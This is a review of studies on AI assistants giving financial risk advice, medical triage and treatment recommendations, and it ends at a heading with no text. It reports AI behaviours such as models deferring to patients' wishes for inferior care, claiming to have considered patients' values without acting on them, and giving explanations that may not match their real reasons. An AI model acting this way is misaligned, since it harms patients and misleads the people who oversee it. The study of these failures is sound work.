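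λ = (ρ − R²)/(1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21)/(1 − 0.21) = 0.33

estimated attitude = m + λ(x − m)

The four answers can be numbered from 1, the most cautious, to 4. If a client's circumstances predict an answer of 2 and the client answers 3, the estimate is 2.33. If the same client answers 2 next time, the estimate falls to 2, which is only a third of the drop in the answer. A model that moves its advice by 26 points per level, about the average for the seven models, should therefore move it by about 9 points.

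In *Imputing Risk Tolerance From Survey Responses*, Kimball, Sahm and Shapiro (2008) made a similar correction to answers about lifetime income. Some people said they would accept an even chance of doubling or halving their income, but not of doubling it or losing three-quarters. Taken at face value, that answer implies a γ of 1 or less, so under the Merton rule and the earlier market assumptions, they should borrow to buy shares. After allowing for response error, the estimated average γ for people who give this answer is 5.1, which puts about 30% of savings in shares. Across all six answers, the corrected averages range only from 10.4 to 4.0.

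To apply Kelley's method to a model, researchers need to know how it would advise a client whose attitude to risk was certain. Bakshi and colleagues approximated this by adding a note telling the models that answers to the risk question were very reliable. Five of the seven models responded to the client's answer almost the same way with or without the note, so they had apparently been treating the answer as reliable already. Without the note, Claude Haiku 5.5 responded 89% as strongly as with it, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 77%, whereas the formula calls for 33%.

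By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as it should have. The result depends on five assumptions:

- The answer is true attitude plus noise, and the noise is unrelated to the attitude.
- The noise is also unrelated to the client's age, wealth and other facts.
- The model's advice changes in proportion to the answer and the facts.
- The correlation between repeated answers measures their reliability.
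- When a model is told that the answer is very reliable, it responds to it as if it were the client's true attitude.

The last assumption is hard to check. A model might ignore the note and go on discounting the answer, in which case 2.4 to 3.3 is too high, or it might take the note as a request to lean harder on the answer, in which case the range is too low. The fourth assumption fails if some people really changed their minds, because the correlation then understates reliability. Bakshi and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with higher values of ρ:

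| Reliability, ρ | Basis for the figure | λ | Actual swing compared with the formula's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | US survey, two years apart | 0.33 | 2.4 to 3.3 times |
| 0.57 | Laboratory ratings, six months apart | 0.46 | 1.8 to 2.4 times |
| 0.68 | Average of the self-rated risk measures in the laboratory study | 0.59 | 1.4 to 1.8 times |
| 0.80 | Higher than any single-question retest the researchers know of | 0.75 | 1.1 to 1.5 times |

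*An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives a correlation of 0.8 as evidence of a reliable measure. Even at that level, six of the models overreact, though Claude Sonnet 5.5 no longer clearly does. Bagaïni and colleagues' estimate of 0.61 is probably a better guide than the two-year correlation, because it separates random error from real change. At a reliability of 0.6, the models' advice moves 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the formula allows, so they probably overreact by a factor of about two.

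Bakshi and colleagues did not measure harm, because they observed only recommendations and not their effect on anyone's savings. The portfolio formula gives a rough idea of the stakes. Suppose a client with γ = 4 and $100,000 in savings should hold 39% in shares, but picks the neighbouring answer by mistake. If the recommended holding moves by 26 percentage points in response, the client loses about $440 a year. If it moves by 9 points, the loss is about $50. But suppose the client's attitude really has changed by one level, and 39% is the right holding for the new attitude. An adviser who moves only 9 of the 26 points then leaves the portfolio 17 points from the right holding, and the client loses about $190 a year. The adviser can't tell from the answer alone whether the client made a mistake or had a change of attitude.

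### Warning the model

A developer could tell the model that the client's answer is noisy. Bakshi and colleagues added a note saying that answers to the question were not very reliable and that about 4 in 10 people choose a different statement a couple of years later. With the note, the average swing fell by 4.0 to 8.7 points for six of the models and by 1.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol.

The warning also changed the advice for clients who had been clear about what they wanted. For those who had refused to take any financial risk, the models recommended 22% in shares on average, up from 4% without the warning. For clients who had given either of the two boldest answers, they recommended 6 to 8 percentage points less in shares.

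Kelley's formula would also raise the figure for some cautious clients. A client who answers 1 but whose circumstances predict a 2 gets an estimate of 1.67. But the formula moves each client towards what their own circumstances predict, and it would have changed the average recommendation by only about 2 points. The models gave more weight to age and pulled clients towards much the same middle portfolio. A recommendation of 22% may be an improvement for a client who ticked the wrong box, but it overrules a client who meant the refusal. Whether an assistant should ever do that is partly an ethical question.

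### Asking more questions

Adding information about the client's attitude made the models' advice steadier but also less personal, though it should reduce the noise without this side effect. Bakshi and colleagues added the client's answers to three questions from the laboratory study, about how likely the client would be to put money into a growth fund, a conservative share and government bonds. For six models, the swing fell by 1.5 to 5.4 points, but the differences in advice between clients shrank by about as much. The models also became more cautious, recommending 5.8 to 12.1 points less in shares on average.

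In theory, a well-designed questionnaire should help, though these three questions are a poor test of that because they ask about particular products. If a client answers three equally good questions about the same attitude, and the errors are independent, averaging the answers raises reliability from 0.47 to 0.73. With the same facts about the client, λ rises from 0.33 to about 0.60, so an adviser can respond almost twice as strongly to what the client says. Bagaïni and colleagues found that measures with several questions are considerably more reliable than single questions. *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components* reports that a general risk score built from 39 measures in the Basel–Berlin study reached a reliability of 0.85 after six months, though few clients would complete 39 tests to open a savings plan.

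The type of question also matters. Kimball and colleagues criticise the US survey's four statements because each person has to decide what "average" or "substantial" risk means. Their own questions about lifetime income are much more precise, yet the correlation between answers two years apart was only 0.27. Behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries, are no more reliable. Bagaïni and colleagues put their reliability at 0.25, and Mata and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.2 between lottery choices five years apart. Different kinds of measure also correlate only weakly with one another, at 0.17 on average, so an adviser who combines a questionnaire with a lottery game may be averaging two different things.

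### Asking about the change

When a returning client's answer changes, the adviser can also ask why. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with 200 households. The model saw the client's previous answer and a new one, one level away. In one version the client had picked the wrong statement, and in another they had deliberately changed their mind. The model advised at once, after the warning about noise, or after a fixed question on whether the change was deliberate, a misunderstanding or a sign of uncertainty. The researchers scripted the client's reply.

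The table shows the average change in recommended shares across the seven models, in percentage points. An ideal adviser would have a low figure in the first column and a high one in the second.

| | Client picked the wrong statement | Client confirmed the change |
|---|---|---|
| Advice at once | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| Warning about noise | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| Clarifying question | 1.9 | 36.8 |

The warning roughly halved the response to both mistakes and real changes, because it gave the model no way to distinguish them. The question removed nearly all of the response to mistakes and slightly strengthened the response to confirmed changes. It worked for every model, although Claude Sonnet 5.5 also became slightly more cautious with clients whose answer had stayed the same, recommending 2.8 points less in shares. Putting the question and reply into a single prompt worked about as well as a conversation,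 so the benefit came from the content of the client's reply.

Real clients will be harder to interpret. The scripted clients gave clear replies, and none said they were unsure, which may be the honest answer for many people. A client who sees their previous answer may also repeat it to seem consistent. The model did not have to detect the discrepancy or come up with the question on its own. An assistant without a record of earlier answers cannot make the comparison, but it could still ask about an answer that conflicts with the client's circumstances.

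### Would a human adviser do better?

Bakshi and colleagues did not give human advisers the same test and do not claim that they do better. Human advisers also depend on what clients tell them. Leuermann and Roth (2012), in *Does good advice come cheap?*, asked 90 financial professionals and 77 other people to predict how much of a €100,000 lottery win each of eight strangers would put into a risky investment. Both groups relied mainly on the stranger's gender and self-rated willingness to take risks, and their own attitudes to risk affected their predictions. The professionals' predictions were more accurate.

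Human advisers may pass on less of the noise because their advice depends less on the client's answer. Bakshi and colleagues cite a finding by Rumpf's group that one model's advice was about three times as sensitive to stated risk tolerance as advice from people. An adviser who responds a third as strongly as the model comes close to the discount given by Kelley's formula for the US survey, though probably by accident. The weaker response keeps the advice steadier when a client ticks the wrong box, but it also makes the adviser slower to respond when the client has really changed their mind.

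## Why do health assistants misjudge how urgent a case is?

A health assistant may tell someone with a dangerous asthma attack to see a doctor in a day or two because it has underestimated the danger, or because it has judged the danger correctly but set too high a threshold for recommending hospital. Researchers have tried to tell these two faults apart using the results of a widely reported test of ChatGPT Health.

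### A test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and a team from Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) used 30 medical situations, each written in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as blood tests and pulse. Each of the 60 descriptions had 16 variants, making 960 questions in total. The variants changed the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family played the symptoms down, and whether the patient faced obstacles to getting care.

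Each prompt asked for a short explanation, one of four levels of care and a confidence score. It also told ChatGPT Health to rely only on the information in the message and to choose a level even if it would normally ask questions first. Three doctors used clinical guidelines to set the right answers. Half of the descriptions had one right level, and the rest had two neighbouring levels that the doctors accepted. The table covers the 480 answers to descriptions with one right level.

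| Right level of care | Answers | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The 65% over-triage rate is less alarming than it may seem. According to Healthcare Brew (2026), ChatGPT Health sent none of the stay-at-home patients to hospital and instead suggested steps such as booking an appointment. Over-triage of these patients also fell from 95% to 34% when the description included measurements.

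The odds ratio of 11.7 for reassurance from friends or family makes its effect look larger than it was. In case descriptions with two acceptable levels of urgency, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the advice shifted in 13.3% of answers with the reassurance and 3.3% without it. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, and 96% of all answers to these descriptions stayed within the range the doctors accepted. When only one level was right, the reassurance had no significant effect.

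ChatGPT Health's errors overstated the urgency of mild cases and understated the urgency of severe ones. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that very mild and very severe cases may be rare in the text that models learn from. But a consistent weighing of outcomes could produce the same pattern, because the four levels of care are separated by three thresholds, and each can be set high or low. An adviser who thinks that appointments cost little and hospital visits cost a great deal would send many mild cases to a doctor and hesitate to send anyone to hospital.

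### Two conditions behind the 52%

The 64 emergency answers come from only four descriptions, each in 16 variants. Two describe a worsening asthma attack, and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team also tested four textbook emergencies.

| Emergency | Missed, symptoms and history only | Missed, with measurements |
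|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis, torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. ChatGPT Health missed 17% of emergencies across all six conditions, and 3% without asthma. These figures don't estimate how often it would miss emergencies in everyday use, because they depend on which conditions the researchers picked. The team ran the textbook cases more than two weeks after the others, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

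Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT Health recognises obvious emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is likely to progress. This fits the asthma answers, in which it repeatedly noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences. However, the conclusion is based on two conditions, and the product usually got one of them right.

The written explanations suggest different causes for different conditions. For asthma, ChatGPT Health often wrote that the attack did not look immediately life-threatening, as if it had estimated a low chance of an emergency. For ketoacidosis, it sometimes named the condition correctly but still advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, although guidelines treat even mild ketoacidosis as an emergency. The error in those answers was in the step from diagnosis to action. However, a model's explanation may not reflect what produced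 its answer.

OpenAI objected to the design of the ChatGPT Health test. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the test was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". OpenAI also told Medical Economics that it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, that few users had access so far, and that it was still working on safety. The researchers reply that their tidy descriptions should have made the task easier, since real patients leave things out, as they did in the Oxford experiment. But the test also prevented the product from asking questions.

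### Poor judgement or a high bar?

Yamin and colleagues reused these descriptions to test whether models misjudge urgency because they estimate probabilities poorly or because they weigh errors poorly. They asked six models, each at three levels of reasoning, for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, and asked in a separate prompt whether the patient should go to the emergency department, yes or no. One of the models was GPT-5-mini, which ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on at the time.

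Suppose a nurse ranks patients from most to least likely to be an emergency, using probabilities from a model. If she sends only the first few to hospital, she will send hardly anyone needlessly but will miss many emergencies. As she moves the cut-off down the list, she catches more emergencies but also sends more people who don't need to go. Plotting the share of emergencies caught against the share of other patients sent needlessly, for every possible cut-off, gives a trade-off curve. Changing the weight given to missed emergencies relative to needless hospital visits moves the cut-off to another point on the same curve. Better medical judgement raises the whole curve, because more of the emergencies are near the top of the list.

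The area under the curve is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen emergency above a randomly chosen non-emergency, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All the models scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on the main set of cases. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of the emergencies, with false alarms for about 10% of other patients. When no cost ratio was stated, the other models in the main comparison caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies, with false alarms for 12% to 28% of other patients.

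When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by about half, with no increase in false alarms. They conclude that much of the under-triage came from an unstated preference against sending people to hospital, and that limited medical judgement was not the main cause.

However, a lower cut-off normally catches more emergencies but also raises more false alarms. An improvement without more false alarms suggests that part of the original shortfall had another cause, as Yamin and colleagues acknowledge. Even with false alarms for 10% of patients, GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed ChatGPT Health to catch more than 48% of emergencies, and no relative weighting of missed emergencies and false alarms explains the difference. They raise the possibility that the product didn't follow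 a single consistent rule. Its crisis banner for people with suicidal thoughts was inconsistent. In one scenario, Ramaswamy and colleagues saw the banner in all 16 variants without test results and in none of the 16 that added normal results.

Yamin and colleagues also could not rerun the product, because the January version is no longer available and OpenAI has not published the product's instructions or safeguards. Their comparison therefore changes the product's set-up, the stated cost ratio and the question all at once. The question had four possible answers in the original test and two in theirs.

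The scores also depend on which cases are included. All 64 emergencies in the main analysis are asthma or ketoacidosis, so the scores of 0.95 to 0.99 measure how well models rank those two conditions above everything else. The main analysis also leaves out 384 cases in which doctors hesitated between the emergency department and an appointment within 24–48 hours, and a cost ratio matters most in such doubtful cases. When Yamin and colleagues counted these cases as emergencies and added the textbook cases, the scores fell to between 0.88 and 0.94 for the models with high reasoning. Stating a cost ratio of 5 or 10 still raised the share of emergencies GPT-5-mini caught by about 30%, with only slightly more false alarms. This wider set gives better evidence that stating a cost ratio helps, because it covers many more conditions.

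The false alarms were also mild. Ramaswamy and colleagues' tables imply about 50 among 512 patients, nearly all for people a doctor could reasonably have wanted to see within 24–48 hours. A hospital might not count these patients' visits as needless.

### How closely models follow a stated ratio

Yamin and colleagues tried seven ratios for how serious a missed emergency is compared with a needless visit, from 100 times less serious to 100 times more. For each, they used the same kind of logit model as in their work on heart disease and diabetes to work out the ratio that best explained the language model's decisions.

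GPT and DeepSeek models that could reason before answering followed most of the cost ratios closely, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to the ratios when reasoning was off. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted in the right direction but by too little, especially at extreme ratios. Giving the models a probability threshold instead of a cost ratio produced similar results. In most settings, 80% to 100% of a model's decisions agreed with its own probabilities and the fitted ratio.

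With no stated ratio, all 18 combinations of model and reasoning level leaned moderately or strongly towards safety. None showed the reluctance that Yamin and colleagues attribute to ChatGPT Health, including the model it reportedly ran on. The reluctance may therefore have come from the product's instructions or the format of the original test. It may also be partly an artefact of the models' probabilities, most of which were poorly calibrated.

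### When a wrong probability looks like a preference

Suppose a model sends patients to hospital whenever it estimates at least a 10% chance of an emergency. By its own estimates, it treats a missed emergency as nine times as bad as a needless trip. But if 40% of the patients it rates at 10% turn out to be emergencies, the real threshold is 40%, and the model is treating a missed emergency as only 1.5 times as bad, so it is much less cautious than it looks. If a clinic then sets the ratio at 5:1 and the model applies it, the model will raise its cut-off from 10% to 17% on its own scale and miss more emergencies than before.

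One remedy is to take the threshold out of the model's hands. In the method Yamin and colleagues propose, a hospital collects cases that its own doctors have reviewed, chooses a cost ratio, and finds the cut-off on the model's probabilities that would have caused the least harm. Suppose it has 100 such cases, of which ten are emergencies:

| Cut-off on the model's probability | Emergencies missed | Needless referrals | Total cost at 5:1 | Total cost at 1:1 |
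|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 5 | 20 | 8 |
| 10% | 1 | 12 | 17 | 13 |
| 5% | 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

A hospital that considers missing an urgent case five times as bad as a false alarm should use a cut-off of 10%, rather than the 17% given by the standard formula, because this model underestimates the probability that a case is urgent. A hospital that considers the two errors equally bad should use 30%. Adjusting the cut-off improves decisions but doesn't correct the model's probabilities.

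The method works only while the model puts patients in roughly the right order and its errors stay the same. An update to the model, or a change in the kind of patients who use it, could make the cut-off wrong, so the hospital would have to recheck it periodically. The method also needs enough emergencies of different kinds, because a cut-off fitted to the 64 main cases would in effect be a cut-off for asthma and ketoacidosis.

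A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for reviewed cases. ChatGPT Health's confidence averaged 79% when its advice was right and 76% when it was wrong. After Ramaswamy and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each description, confidence no longer predicted accuracy.

### The effect of multiple choice

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, attribute much of the under-triage to making models choose from lettered options. They gave five models the same asthma case 25 times in each format. With four lettered options, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 16% of answers, Gemini 3 Flash in 24% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. With free-text answers, all three recommended it every time. Since these models could identify the emergency and recommend hospital care, their choice of letter can't be explained by a wrong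 probability estimate or a wrong weighting of missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals.

The effect was far from universal. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats. Across 17 scenarios, messages written as a patient might write them raised accuracy only from 63.6% to 70.1%. With the exact prompts from the Mount Sinai test, GPT-5.2 got all 16 asthma variants right, while Claude Opus 4.6 got seven. Removing the test instructions improved some models' results and worsened others'.

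The paper's title overstates its results. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not have access to ChatGPT Health, and they used language models to write the 17 scenarios. They also had two of the five tested models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judge the free-text answers, including their own. But they do show that the 52% figure depends heavily on how the question is asked.

In a follow-up, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked inside three small open models to find where the format makes a difference. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether a case was an emergency. While the model was processing the patient's description, the classifier separated emergencies from other cases almost perfectly in either format, with an area under the curve of at least 0.95. Just before the model answered,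 the area under the curve had fallen to between 0.80 and 0.88 in the two Gemma models and to near chance in Qwen3-8B.

An earlier version of the paper named "internal representation" as the cause in its title, but the current one places the strongest signs of the problem near the choice of answer. This resembles what Yamin and colleagues found without looking inside the models, that they can rank cases well and still act badly on them. But the classifier shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. When the researchers altered the internal features linked to the format, at most two of 60 answers changed. Free text helped only the smallest model, by 17 percentage points, while the other two did somewhat worse with it.

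### When the facts arrive one at a time

All of these tests gave the model the whole case at once, but a triage nurse hears the main complaint first and learns the rest by asking questions and taking measurements. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models increasingly long portions of conversations between a nurse and a patient. At each stage, the models rated the case on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale that hospitals use. The researchers scored agreement with the correct level from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect) and penalised large errors more heavily.

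The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given complete records. Every model did worse when given conversations, and seeing more of a conversation did not significantly improve their scores. In a further test on 50 conversations, models and clinicians could choose when to give their final rating. The best model scored 0.295, and three emergency clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94. Most of the models gave their rating in the first half of the conversation, while the clinicians tended to wait.

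To find out what the models relied on, Srirag and colleagues removed parts of the conversation. Removing the first four turns, which contain the main complaint, changed the models' scores at every later stage, while removing later turns made almost no difference. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 could list the warning signs in the later turns when asked, so the models had not simply overlooked them. But in the four open models, the probability of the correct urgency level typically fell to between a half and a sixth of its starting value as the conversation went on.

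Changing the cost ratio would not fix this, because it only moves the cut-off, and here the patients are ranked in the wrong order. The high scores that Yamin and colleagues report may therefore hold only when someone has already gathered and written down the facts. The comparison has weaknesses, since language models wrote most of the conversations and the five-level scale reflects how many hospital resources a patient will need as well as how urgent the case is. Turning on reasoning did not help most of the models.

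In a conversation, an assistant can also ask another question before choosing between hospital and home. In Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model, a doctor whose estimate falls in a middle range should order a test before deciding, and a question is the easiest test to run. *CARE-Bench* checked whether models ask by giving 11 of them messages that revealed a patient's situation in up to three steps, then sorting each free-text reply by what it told the patient to do next. Even with a short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action, the models asked for more information in only 33.5% of the cases where they should have, and often recommended care first.

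Replies can also contain several recommendations at once. When a user wrote only that they felt dizzy, ChatGPT advised sitting down and sipping water, listed more than a dozen reasons to call an ambulance, and asked its questions at the end. Such a reply is hard to call wrong because it covers every possibility, but the user still has to judge how urgent their case is.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that models have enough knowledge to ask about missing facts, but that nothing in their training leads them to do so, because they are trained to continue the text and please the user. This is plausible, but the habit seems fairly easy to change. In the Fitbit study, versions of the assistant that had to interview the user first were more accurate. Asking good questions may still not be enough. In *ELICITED*, Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) tested models separately on questioning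 a simulated patient and on rating a finished conversation, and the models that did well on one task did not consistently do well on the other.

### How hospital staff compare

Human triage is less accurate than the three clinicians' scores suggest. Zhu and colleagues cite a study of more than five million emergency visits in the US, in which staff gave 32.2% of patients the wrong level on the same five-level scale. They gave only 3.3% of patients too low a priority, so in about nine in ten errors the priority was too high.

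ChatGPT Health gave the wrong urgency level in 34% of the Mount Sinai answers that had one right level, almost the same overall rate. But it under-triaged 9% of patients, and only about three-quarters of its errors were over-triage. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures come from different scales and different patients, and the Mount Sinai team deliberately included many extreme cases. Hospital staff can also see the patient and look again an hour later if they set the priority too low. Someone at home who has been told to wait a day or two may have nobody to notice that they are getting worse, which is a reason for a home assistant to give more weight to avoiding under-triage, relative to over-triage, than a triage desk does.

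## Do treatment recommendations follow what patients say they value?

Some medical decisions are preference-sensitive, meaning that the right choice depends on what the patient cares about. Doctors can usually agree that someone with a severe asthma attack should go to hospital, but whether someone with advanced cancer should put up with months of nausea to live longer depends on that person's priorities. An assistant that helps with such decisions has to find out the patient's priorities and let them affect its recommendation.

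### One treatment, two patients

Suppose a cancer patient would have about 18 good months without treatment. Treatment would extend this to 24 months on average, but with tiredness and nausea throughout. One patient feels that a month with these side effects is worth 90% of a good month. For her, treatment is worth 24 × 0.9 = 21.6 good months, so she should have it. Another patient puts the figure at 60%. For him, treatment is worth only 14.4 good months, so he should decline. Treatment is the better option only for patients who put the figure above 75% (18/24). Even without a medical mistake, each patient would lose the equivalent of 3.6 good months by following the recommendation meant for the other.

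Attitude to risk can reverse the choice again. Suppose half of treated patients live for 40 months and the other half for only 8, so that the average is still 24. For the first patient, these outcomes are worth 36 and 7.2 good months. If she is averse to risk about the length of her life, with γ = 1, her certainty equivalent is 16.1 good months. That is less than the 18 she can count on without treatment, so she should decline it, but an adviser who knows only that side effects don't bother her much would recommend it.

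*End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which a majority of seriously ill patients considered incontinence, or needing a breathing or feeding tube to live, to be as bad as death or worse. These patients would gain nothing from extra months in such a state.

### How doctors misjudge preferences

Shared decision-making combines the doctor's knowledge of the treatments with the patient's knowledge of their own priorities. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) describes it as three conversations. The doctor first explains that there is more than one reasonable option and that the best one depends on what matters to the patient. The doctor and patient then go through the benefits and harms of each option, including waiting. Finally, the patient chooses or asks for a recommendation, and the doctor checks the patient's priorities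 before giving one.

Mulley and colleagues argue that doctors often misdiagnose patients' preferences and seldom find out. They describe two women who had breast surgery they didn't need. Linda did not have cancer, but the hospital had mixed up her test results. Susan, who is 78 and has heart failure, did have cancer. She later learned that a friend had chosen hormone therapy instead, expecting to die of something else first, and realised that she would have preferred the same. The hospital started an inquiry into Linda's case, but nobody investigated Susan's.

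Doctors in one study believed 71% of breast cancer patients would rate keeping their breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. For patients considering chemotherapy, doctors believed 96% would give top priority to living as long as possible, but only 59% did. Patients also change their minds when they learn more. In a Toronto trial, a decision aid (a tool that sets out the options and their risks) reduced the share of heart patients who preferred surgery from 75% to 58%. These figures come from separate studies cited in one paper, and two of its three authors had financial ties to companies that produce such aids.

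A patient's first choice of treatment reflects both their values and their beliefs about medicine, and those beliefs may be wrong. Mulley and colleagues want doctors to work out what the patient would choose if fully informed. Hospitals don't always follow even the wishes patients express. In one study of end-of-life care, the orders in the medical record matched the patient's stated preferences only 30.2% of the time, a rate that even a far from perfect assistant could improve on.

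### Acknowledging a preference without acting on it

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested whether models change their recommendations when a patient says what they value. Four models advised a doctor on two cases drawn from the notes of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no regular doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

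Each case ended with one of 13 statements. Twelve expressed a preference, such as wanting the safest option, being willing to take higher risks for a better outcome, or valuing quality of life over length of life. The thirteenth was that the patient had stated no preference. Each model answered every version once, making 104 trials, and scored its own recommendation from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). Basu predicted which way the score should move for eight of the statements.

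| Model | Score with no stated preference | Average change after a stated preference | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 points | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 points | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 points | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 points | 5 of 8 |

Every response marked the patient's values as acknowledged, yet the models' scores moved by only 13% to 27% of the four points available. The acknowledgement means little because the models had instructions to take stated preferences into account, and the answer form included a true-or-false field for having acknowledged them.

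The averages understate how responsive the models were because they include four statements that Basu didn't expect to change the score. These covered how many options the patient wanted to hear about or how complicated a treatment they could manage. Without them, the average changes range from about 0.7 to 1.2 points.

A small change may also mean that the default already suited the patient. Claude started at 2.0 and moved by 2 points for a patient willing to take risks, but by 0.5 for one who wanted the safest option. GPT-5.2 started at 3.5 and moved by 0.5 points for the first patient and 1.5 for the second. If all these changes went in the expected direction, both models ended at 4.0 for the first patient, while for the second Claude ended at 1.5 and GPT-5.2 at 2.0. The difference between their defaults would then matter most to patients who say nothing about risk.

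Basu also tried six changes to the prompt, using only GPT-5.2 and the chest discomfort case. With the original prompt, the score moved by 0.67 points on average, and in the expected direction for four of the eight statements.

| Change to the prompt | Average change in score | Expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| Score each treatment against several criteria | 0.92 points | 5 of 8 |
| State its own default leanings first | 0.92 points | 5 of 8 |
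| Say what it would recommend for the opposite values | 0.92 points | 4 of 8 |
| Follow worked examples | 0.92 points | 4 of 8 |
| List the patient's values first | 0.58 points | 4 of 8 |
| Have a second prompt review the recommendation | 0.67 points | 4 of 8 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the better direction scores come from a single extra statement. The review could not have helped, because Basu recorded the reviewer's criticism but did not pass it back to the model.

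The experiment used two cases and ran each version once, so it is too small to show how often patients would get unsuitable advice. It also relies on the models' scores for their own recommendations. No clinician checked whether those scores matched the treatments, or judged how much a good doctor would have changed the recommendation to fit the patient's values.

*When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) found that models can defer too easily to patients' preferences. When simulated patients preferred care that was inferior for their case, the models had switched to inferior care by the fifth turn of the conversation 45.3% of the time, compared with 14.5% when the patient was neutral. The figures were almost the same when a caregiver spoke for the patient.

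A model can have both faults. Basu's patients mostly described what they valued, while these patients favoured a particular kind of care. A good adviser treats values and treatment preferences differently. When a patient's choice seems inconsistent with their stated priorities, Mulley and colleagues recommend that the doctor point this out and encourage the patient to think further.

### When values conflict

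In a larger study, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models and 25 US physicians 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. The options put four principles of medical ethics in conflict: respecting the patient's wishes (autonomy), acting in the patient's interest (beneficence), avoiding harm (nonmaleficence) and fairness (justice). In one case, the choice was between holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily and letting them leave. Every case stated what the patient or their representative wanted.

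The researchers scored each option +1 for a principle it promoted, −1 for one it violated and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the second option's score from the first's gives a difference, Δ, for each principle. They then looked for the weights, w, that best explained each decision-maker's choices:

log odds of choosing option 1 = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

Suppose option 1 respects a patient's refusal and option 2 overrides it, so Δ_A is 2. Option 2 prevents a harm that option 1 causes, so Δ_N is −2. If a decision-maker gives autonomy a weight of 1 and avoiding harm a weight of 0.5, the log odds of choosing option 1 are (1 × 2) + (0.5 × −2) = 1, so the decision-maker respects the refusal 73% of the time. A final step turns the weights into shares that add up to 100%.

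Autonomy had a share of 43.7% for the physicians as a group, but only 6% to 13% for GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The other eight models were no further from the physician group than most individual physicians were.

These percentages exaggerate the difference in behaviour. In the example above, the final step would give autonomy a share almost seven times as large as that of avoiding harm, although the refusal is chosen only 73% of the time. The shares also depend on judgements about which principles each option serves. When other physicians redid those judgements, the order of the four principles stayed the same for only two of the 12 models. GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest from the physicians, so the finding that these three models have unusual priorities is more reliable than any exact share.

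Individual models rarely varied their answers, even when physicians disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option had the support of more than 70% of physicians. But a typical model, given each case ten times, made the same recommendation at least nine times in about 82% of cases. Its explanations usually mentioned values on both sides. As in Basu's experiment, a model's mention of a value is poor evidence that the value affected its decision.

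Chandak and colleagues tested what would change three models' decisions by rewriting the ethically important sentences. Rewording them changed fewer than 9% of decisions and reversing their meaning changed 23%, compared with 3% from asking the same question again. The models were therefore responding to more than wording, but most decisions stayed the same even when the ethical considerations pointed the other way. Some of these unchanged decisions may have been right, since the medical facts still counted.

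Chandak and colleagues warn that this consistency could become a problem if many patients rely on one model. A patient who disagrees with a doctor's priorities can look for another doctor, but everyone who uses the same assistant gets much the same priorities. The physicians in the study were volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres. Nobody could ask questions or propose a third option, although in practice a compromise might resolve some of these dilemmas.

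### Copying doctors' priorities

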